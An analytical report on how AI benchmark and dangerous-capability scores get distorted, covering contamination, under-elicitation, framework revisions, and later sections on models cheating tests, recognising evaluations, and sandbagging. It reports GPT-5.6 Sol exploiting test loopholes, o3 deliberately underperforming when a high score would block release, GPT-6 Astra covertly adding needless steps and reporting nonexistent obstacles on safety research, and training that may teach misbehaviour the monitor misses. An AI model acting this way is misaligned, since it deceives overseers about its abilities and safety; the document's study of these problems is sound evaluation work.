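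Lax tests are a problem on SWE-bench Verified too. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that stronger tests lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points and changed the rank of all 30 leading systems. So faulty tests can raise or lower a score, and correcting for contamination alone would not make it accurate.

### Training on Arena requests

Chatbot Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, but its users ask similar questions from month to month. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

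Singh and colleagues estimated how much a developer gains by training on the requests its models receive on Arena. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount, but with different shares of Arena data. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o judging each copy's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also ran MMLU to see whether any improvement carried over to a different kind of test.

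| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. The ArenaHard result is strong evidence that such data helps on Arena-like requests, although it comes from one small model scored by an AI judge. The MMLU result is weaker evidence that the gains are limited to those requests, because MMLU's multiple-choice questions would not show whether a model had become better at answering open requests. Real requests from another website would have been a fairer comparison. Users whose requests resemble those on Arena may benefit from this kind of tuning.

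### Who could see FrontierMath

Epoch AI kept the FrontierMath problems off the web to prevent contamination, but its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50.

Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score of more than 25% in December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but did not explain OpenAI's ownership and access until January 2025. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about these arrangements, and Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

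Epoch said in a reply in the thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. Such a promise is hard to enforce. It also does not clearly cover using FrontierMath scores to choose between training methods, though OpenAI denied that the data had guided o3's development at all.

As bruce noted in *bruce's Shortform*, the held-out set did not exist yet. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch "can't vouch for it" before an independent test. Romer reports in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that Glazer also thought OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about such results. That goes too far, since OpenAI uses its scores to attract customers and investors,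 but a false score would have been risky because Epoch could test the released model.

Epoch AI has since compared how later OpenAI models perform on problems the company can access and on problems held out from it. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. Five of those eight were held out, although only 20 of the 48 were, so this result gives no sign that access helped.

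Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the same comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. In the easier Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in the easier tiers, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from −5 to 25 points. The comparison gives no good evidence of an unfair advantage, but it is too small to rule one out.

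Keeping the problems private also meant that fewer people could find mistakes in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### How much progress is inflated

Nobody can yet give a figure for the field as a whole. For a single benchmark, the share would be:

inflated share = 1 − (gain on an equally hard fresh test / gain on the public benchmark)

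If newer models beat older ones by 20 points on the public benchmark and by 16 on the fresh test, a fifth of the reported improvement would be false. This calculation needs results for both older and newer models on the same fresh test. Most of the studies above compare scores at one point in time, so they can suggest that a score is several points too high, but not how much of the improvement is false. If older models had benefited from leaks just as much, the improvement could be entirely real.

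Many gains carry over to new problems. The leading models of 2024 did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and in 2026 Kimi-K3.1-Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the changed programming tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, which is consistent with developers improving general abilities. This correlation is weaker evidence than results on a fresh test, because a developer that tunes to one famous benchmark has reason to tune to the others.

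Broken tasks also cannot explain the whole rise on SWE-bench Pro. They make up about 30% of the test, so they can account for at most about 30 of the 57 points gained in eight months. The remaining 27 or so points must have come from sound tasks, though contamination may have contributed to those gains too.

A lead of a few points is much easier to produce. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was 5 points ahead of the next base model before the researchers removed credit for leaked items. A leak that added 5 points to its average would have been enough to produce that lead.

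## Dangerous-capability tests, where the developer gains from a low score

A developer can lower its model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by doing less work, whereas raising a benchmark score takes extra work, such as testing many versions or training on similar questions. A model given few tools, a single attempt or a clumsy prompt will probably score below its real ability. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, whether the developer intended it or just didn't try hard enough.

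### From a score to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs each set of capability thresholds with an approach to safeguards. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains that it works out how a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum ability needed to cause it. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so the company has to choose tests and decide which scores would be worrying.

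Google also sets alert thresholds well below its capability thresholds. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the capability threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one alert threshold, for help with cyberattacks, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. When a model reaches a capability threshold, Google carries out a safety case review before launch, which is a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level (Google DeepMind, 2025). A developer whose model scores low enough can skip this work and release the model sooner.

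Anthropic used dangerous-capability tests to decide whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, needed stricter safeguards. It published many of the thresholds for these tests but kept some of the ones for weapons tests secret.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result | Result that would have raised concern |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs that take a person over an hour | 23% solved | More than 50% |
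| Removing near-duplicate entries from a file | 13% of attempts succeeded | 20% |
| Helping people plan how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.1 times the unaided score | More than 2.8 times |
| Questions about biological weapons | Beat experts on 17 of 33 | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 |
| Long virology tasks | 69.7% | 50% for further evaluation, 80% for stricter safeguards |

The virology result fell in the middle zone, so it did not settle whether stricter safeguards were needed. Anthropic weighed it with the other evidence, kept its existing safeguards and warned that its next model might well need stricter ones.

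The choice of threshold affects the decision as much as the score does. A model as good as the experts would beat them on about half of the weapons questions, if ties were rare. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore roughly reached expert level on this test and was still far below the threshold. For the planning trial, Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement in a real-world trial would bring significant extra risk. But unaided participants averaged 24% to 27%, so even a perfect score would have been about four times as high. Anthropic had a reason to be demanding, since writing a plan doesn't require laboratory skill or access to materials. Even so, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 review by Zach Stein-Perlman, called the thresholds for these two tests "absurd" when Anthropic reported on its next models.

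The review's main criticism is that developers rarely explain how they get from scores to a conclusion. OpenAI's o3 scored near the limit of one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and so were still below its threshold. It did not explain what result would have changed its conclusion.

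### Why a failed test proves little

If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating or having seen the answer, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have brought it out. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. To justify lighter safeguards, a developer needs an upper bound, which is much harder to establish because it has to cover everything a capable attacker might try.

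The number of attempts matters, as it does with retries on a benchmark. If a model has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack on each independent try, a tester who makes ten attempts will probably see only failures, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is a serious problem if each attempt costs a dollar, but perhaps not if each costs a million dollars.

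Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate would probably be easy to improve. AI Lab Watch found that Anthropic and OpenAI later gave models only one attempt on tests of AI research. On hacking tasks, however, Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 5 and 30 attempts.

Some evaluators describe their results as lower bounds. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model it had already tested, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. OpenAI now calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and wants evaluators to state clearly when a score was still rising at the largest budget they tried.

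Alert thresholds like Google's offer some protection, because a model can score somewhat below its real ability and still set off the alert. But they work only if the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous-capability threshold exceeds the shortfall in the score, and a developer that knew the size of the shortfall could correct the score directly.

Under-elicitation doesn't require bad intent, because staff are more likely to recheck disappointing scores than welcome ones. On a bioweapons test the low score is the welcome one, so nobody has an urgent reason to investigate it. (A model might also underperform on purpose, which a later section covers.)

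### What happened when someone tested harder

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether models can find and exploit bugs in how programs handle memory. Meta's testers gave each model the source code of a program and asked for a single input that would break it. The models could not write out their reasoning or use tools. The scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

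Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, thought this set-up was unrealistically hard, because people who look for vulnerabilities form a guess, test it and try again. They built a harness that gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps, and the harness checked its answers automatically.

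On one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. With the new harness, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt and a perfect 1.00 in ten. Without the harness, it scored only 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with the harness and 20 attempts, but 0.72 after the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit a vulnerability.

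Testing a model harder can also overstate its ability. On a second set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some problems had an easy solution the designers had not intended. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

Glazunov and Brand still thought that models had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. So Meta may have been right that the models of 2024 were not very dangerous, but its test could not have shown this.

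This case is weaker evidence about incentives than it seems. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, an earlier post by the 2025 review's author, attributes the low scores to Meta's own models, but the jump from 5% to 100% was in GPT-4 Turbo's score. Meta had little to gain from making a competitor's model look harmless, so a simpler explanation is that nobody put much effort into elicitation. If so, a developer can get a misleadingly low score without trying to. According to the post, Meta listed the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation in its next version of the benchmark but kept the same method.

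A second case concerns RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. On each task, a score of 0 matches a basic solution that the model gets at the start, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the tasks. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic got 0.21 for the previous version of Sonnet, while METR got 0.51 for that same version on the same tasks. If elicitation explains METR's higher score, it made a difference of 0.30, ten times the 0.03 gain from the model upgrade.

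But the two organisations may have scored the runs differently. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a "best-of-k" method on RE-Bench, in which the model gets several runs and only the best one counts. If METR did the same with Sonnet, the method alone could explain most of the gap. For example, if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best of eight runs would average 0.28 higher than a single run. The reviewer acknowledged in the earlier post that he had not investigated METR's scoring.

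Google's RE-Bench score shows how much the scoring rule can matter. According to AI Lab Watch, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15, based on one attempt, and later recalculated the score as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Google's May 2025 model card gives 0.73. At that score, Google still judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its thresholds for AI research.

The higher number is probably more relevant here, because an engineer can easily time several versions of a program and keep the fastest. A single-attempt score would be a better guide to an attack in which one failure alerts the victim.

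Stein-Perlman describes his examples as "cherry-picked" and says that outsiders don't have enough information for a systematic analysis. The cases show that under-elicitation can be severe, but not how severe it usually is. Developers could make this easier to judge by describing how they elicited each result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and recommended more transparency where reporting remains limited.

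### Results before and after safeguards

A model that refuses every question on a weapons test scores zero, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore test the model with its safeguards removed, to measure what it is able to do, and also with them in place, to measure how much of that ability a user can access.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argued that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards, and tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

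| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Both columns of results are needed to compare the models' risks. GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous in the first column alone, although GPT-4o complied far more often. In the second column, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but this is true only while the safeguards hold. If an attacker bypassed them, or stole the model and removed them, o1 would be a much more knowledgeable assistant than Gemini.

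At the time, few developers published results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had published only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. These models are old, and Anthropic's later report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet described hacking tests on both the released version and one trained without refusals.

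Under-elicitation can make a model's safeguards look stronger than they are, just as it can make the model look less dangerous. The compliance rates in the table come from fairly simple requests, and a skilled attacker would try harder. OpenAI reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The experts then had OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically through long tasks.

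### When the tests run out

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models still fail it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on a pass-or-fail version of the benchmark, up from 62% for Opus 4.5. Nobody can now use the benchmark to argue that the best models lack the skills it covers. But passing it doesn't prove that a model can automate AI research, because real projects last longer and are less clearly defined. The developer then has to rely on judgment, which is harder for outsiders to check.

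A developer can also keep using a test after it can no longer rule out danger. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report that it no longer considered a set of laboratory-skill questions valid for that purpose. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models did not mention this and simply stated that the models were below the threshold on those questions.

One alternative is to survey the people who use the model. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic lists a survey of internal model use among its evaluations of AI research ability. Staff see how the model performs over weeks of real work, which no benchmark covers. But they work for the company that would have to pay for stricter safeguards, and many people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. Small surveys are also imprecise. If 20 randomly chosen employees all said that the model could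 not replace a junior researcher, up to 14% of the whole staff might still think that it could (at 95% confidence). Such a survey would be more convincing if the answers were anonymous and the questions were published in advance.

Another option is to measure the outcome itself, as Anthropic's criterion of a sustained doubling in the pace of its research and development does. No model can outgrow this criterion as models outgrow benchmarks. But the company can observe a sustained doubling only after it has happened, and a useful test gives a warning beforehand.

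The result also depends on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose AI makes some tasks five times as fast. If those tasks used to take up 60% of researchers' time, the overall speed-up is 1.92. If they took up 65%, it is 2.08. A five-point difference in the estimate of how researchers spent their time could therefore change whether the company is judged to have crossed the threshold. METR's estimate for Anthropic is just under 2 but possibly higher, so it is equally unclear whether Anthropic has crossed it.

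OpenAI has dealt with uncertainty about cyber ability by asking whether it can rule the ability out. In August 2026, for example, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in an unreleased model. If safeguards are required only when tests demonstrate a danger, a poor test saves the developer money. Requiring safeguards unless tests rule out the danger gives the developer a reason to test well, because a poor test can't rule anything out and so leaves the developer paying for safeguards.

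OpenAI has not always treated missing evidence this way. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should also have triggered safeguards against the model itself pursuing harmful aims (misalignment). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for such autonomy, so the lack of a good test counted in favour of lighter safeguards. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, but no independent body had the authority to settle the question before release.

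### Changing the framework

A developer can also change the rules when a threshold is inconvenient. Revisions are common, and some are necessary because the technology changes quickly. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. The third version, from September 2025, made the rules stricter by extending safety case reviews to large internal uses of models with advanced AI research abilities.

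Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the most disputed. The earlier policy required the company to put matching safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached a certain level of ability. The new version dropped the core commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* magazine that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky described the pressure to declare that models lacked relevant abilities as part of his explanation for the change.

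Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not accept safety commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. She points to financial auditing, where an expert body writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's supervision, and companies don't write the rules for their own audits.

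Karnofsky and the critics mostly agree about the pressure, but disagree about whether to relieve it by weakening the commitment or by imposing it on every developer. If Karnofsky is right, the revision may have made Anthropic's evaluation data more trustworthy, since a high danger score now harms the company less, but it also means that less depends on the data. A rule that bound every developer would keep the consequences of a high score and remove the disadvantage of committing first. Each developer would still have a reason to prefer low scores, so someone else would have to check the tests.

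A developer can also leave the rule in place and decide that it doesn't apply to a particular model. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit was not meant for coding models. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. A score just under the limit is a reason for suspicion, but a single score is much weaker evidence of gaming than the spike in English ambulance times at eight minutes.

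### Reasons to exaggerate danger

Developers have repeatedly announced that a model had reached a danger threshold, sometimes before they were sure, which suggests that they don't always prefer low scores. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the model might have dangerous biological abilities. Google reported the cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI restricted its own staff's work on Astra.

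These decisions are evidence against a simple version of the incentive argument, but a developer's incentives also depend on timing. Declaring that a model has reached a threshold is much easier when the safeguards are ready. In its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report, Anthropic wrote that it was already developing stricter safeguards in case the next model needed them. When the next models came out, it applied those safeguards to Opus 4 and decided that the less capable Sonnet 4 didn't need them. One would expect this from a company that forecast the danger honestly and prepared for it, but also from one that waited to declare the danger until its safeguards were ready.

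In the forum version of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't expect test results to affect safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If he was right, developers would have had little reason to distort the tests. But he wrote this in 2025, and OpenAI's response to its Astra results in August 2026 was substantial.

Other critics think that developers profit from alarming results. When Anthropic limited the first release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers, it said this would give defenders time to secure important systems before other models had similar abilities. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Anthropic published its claims but withheld the model to build excitement before its stock-market debut. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes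 more specific objections from Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI safety engineer. She said Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or reported how often it flagged vulnerabilities that were not real, and that withholding the model kept independent experts from checking the claims. The article also quotes Ajder, who found the claims substantial and did not regard them as "security theatre".

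Khlaaf's objections are useful whatever Anthropic's motives were, because the company could answer them with data. A model whose two thousand reports include a thousand real vulnerabilities is very different from one that produces a million reports to find the same thousand.

Marketing is a more plausible motive for cyber results, which also advertise the model, than for biological ones. Hardly any customer wants help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards against it can annoy legitimate biologists by blocking their questions. A developer that declares that its model has reached a biological threshold may still gain a reputation for building powerful models, but it loses more and gains less than it would from a cyber result, so the declaration is harder to dismiss as marketing.

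## When the model recognises or cheats the test

A developer can run a sensible test carefully, report the result in good faith and still publish a wrong figure because of how the model behaved. The model may gain points without doing the task, act differently because it recognises that it is being tested, or deliberately score lower than it could.

METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. This distorts a result only if the model then acts differently. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI uses the word only when the model also shows awareness of the test, but a model can deliberately underperform in ordinary work too.

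An evaluator can't tell these problems apart from the score alone. Cheating often leaves traces in the record of a run, and an evaluator can confirm it by closing the loophole and repeating the task. To measure the effect of awareness, an evaluator has to keep the task the same, change the cues that suggest a test, and compare the results. To check for sandbagging, the evaluator changes the consequences of a high score. If a model does worse on the same questions when a high score would block its release, lack of ability can't explain the difference. If it does badly whatever the consequences, inability or poor elicitation is more likely.

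### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains how METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. It calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

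| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (95% interval) | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | The model would have failed without cheating |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | The remaining attempts are typical of all attempts |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | A shortcut shows the same ability as a solution |

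An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four cheating attempts and three honest failures. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator excludes the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is therefore below, about or above 20 hours, depending only on how the evaluator counts cheating.

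None of the three assumptions is safe. A model may cheat on a task it could have solved, in which case the standard rule underestimates it. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model, because a shortcut may take no longer on a 20-hour task than on a two-hour one, so the horizon partly measures how many tasks have loopholes. Leaving the attempts out biases the estimate if models cheat more on harder tasks. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

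METR considered none of the numbers a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught the cheating, and METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often models cheat. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, so an outside test meant to check the developer's account relied on the developer's own results.

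Cheating also complicates comparisons between models, because some cheat far more than others. The testing startup Gray Swan measured cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. A gap that large could make the ranking of two models depend on how cheating is scored.

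### How often models recognise a test

The most detailed record of how awareness of being tested develops comes from OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a part of OpenAI's o3 training that used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. The researchers ran alignment tests on versions of the model from different points in this part of training. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The researchers then looked in each version's written reasoning for signs that it was treating the situation as an alignment test.

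The share of samples with these signs rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment tests. On capability tests it stayed at zero. But what the researchers call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the story of the task, increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose on a test where reasoning length barely changed.

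In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain level would block its release. In the other, a score *below* that level would block it. Awareness increased significantly over the run only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

Models may recognise tests more often than they say. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was in a test. For every model, the best classifier had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning it would rank a random test example above a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). In the open Olmo models, this signal was present after the first stage of training, grew during fine-tuning on example answers and then stayed stable. However, detecting the signal doesn't prove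 that the model uses it, and the models' statements often didn't match it.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of being evaluated affects what the model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connected awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

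cheema's complaint is that the system card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Suppose an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts. If all of it came from the 57% below the cut-off, the rate in that group would be 3.5%. If all of it came from the other 43%, the rate among the 57% would be zero. A reader needs the split to know which way to adjust the 2%.

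The other large developers report the same trend. According to thezvi, OpenAI found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Awareness is also much higher in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, which adds that Google's safety report contains evidence both that this matters and that it doesn't. The companies' figures aren't comparable, because a count of written remarks and a reading of internal activity measure different things.

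*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises other people's research, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

### What awareness does to behaviour

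The usual worry is that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and so looks safer than it is. Several experiments support this. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports that inserting remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" into models' reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the models took covert actions. Longterm Wiki reports an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed parts of the model's internal activity associated with tests. The model's stated awareness of being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures are second-hand, and suppressing internal activity can have side effects.

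Telling a model that it is being monitored can also change its behaviour. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study in which researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. On average, models followed the rule more often when a cue suggested monitoring. The increase was about 5 points for one model and about 50 for another. Most of the models were small or old, and responding to an explicit cue is different from noticing small flaws in a test.

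OpenAI's newest study, Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), found the reverse. It compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's Codex. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respects a warning it comes across. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

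The likely reason is that the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. Some took the warning for a malicious instruction that they were supposed to resist. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed the real purpose and 22.8% of the time when they guessed the opposite. This is only a correlation, and the runs with wrong guesses may have been harder in other ways. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the correct purpose raised their success substantially and telling them a false one lowered it.

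The comparison is limited because the test only approximately matched the real cases and all six models came from one company. But it still shows that readers can't correct for awareness by always assuming that a model is less safe than its score indicates, because the same test may make one model look too safe and another too dangerous. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that stated awareness has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. The comparison helps explain that finding.

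### Doing worse on purpose

The version of the o3 test in which a high score would block release gives direct evidence of sandbagging. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples at the end of its ability training, and the released o3, which had also been through alignment training, did so in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the threatened consequences were at least part of the reason, and the behaviour persisted when researchers varied the set-up. Because the test told the model about the consequences, these rates don't estimate how often o3 sandbagged in ordinary evaluations.

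In 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used GPT-6 Astra for everyday safety research, it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. thezvi quotes OpenAI's report in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The company built a coding test with matched tasks, framed either as safety research or as work on improving abilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

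Most of Astra's gap remained after OpenAI removed open refusals and runs in which the reasoning contained a decision to hold back. The gap shrank substantially only after OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. That suggests a link with ethical concerns, but it doesn't prove that the doubt caused the gap, because the filter may also have removed the tasks that looked most harmful or were hardest.

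People disagreed about the motive. Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy, and that a simpler explanation was that Astra finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Much safety research involves tasks that can look harmful out of context, such as getting another model to misbehave. The researcher Neel Nanda replied to a similar defence that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

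For anyone using the figures, the model's concealment matters more than its motive. A developer notices refusals and can test a version of the model with less safety training, but a poor answer given without a refusal looks like inability. If the same reluctance affects tests of weapons knowledge, which look at least as harmful, the developer will underestimate the danger. When GPT-6.2's scores on some biological tests fell slightly, thezvi raised this possibility, but a small fall has many other possible causes.

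### When training spoils the measure

Developers respond to bad test results by training the model to behave better, which can damage the test as a measure. The reason is simple arithmetic:

rate of detected misbehaviour = true rate × share that the monitor catches

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of these cases, so the developer sees a rate of 8%. After training, it sees 1%. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, the true rate has fallen to 1.25%. But if training mainly taught the model to misbehave in ways that the monitor misses, the monitor might now catch only 10% of cases, and the true rate would still be 10%. The developer can't tell these two possibilities apart with the monitor it used in training.

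OpenAI and Apollo faced this problem when they trained two models not to act covertly. OpenAI reported that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But stated awareness of the tests rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* attributes part of the improvement to this rise.

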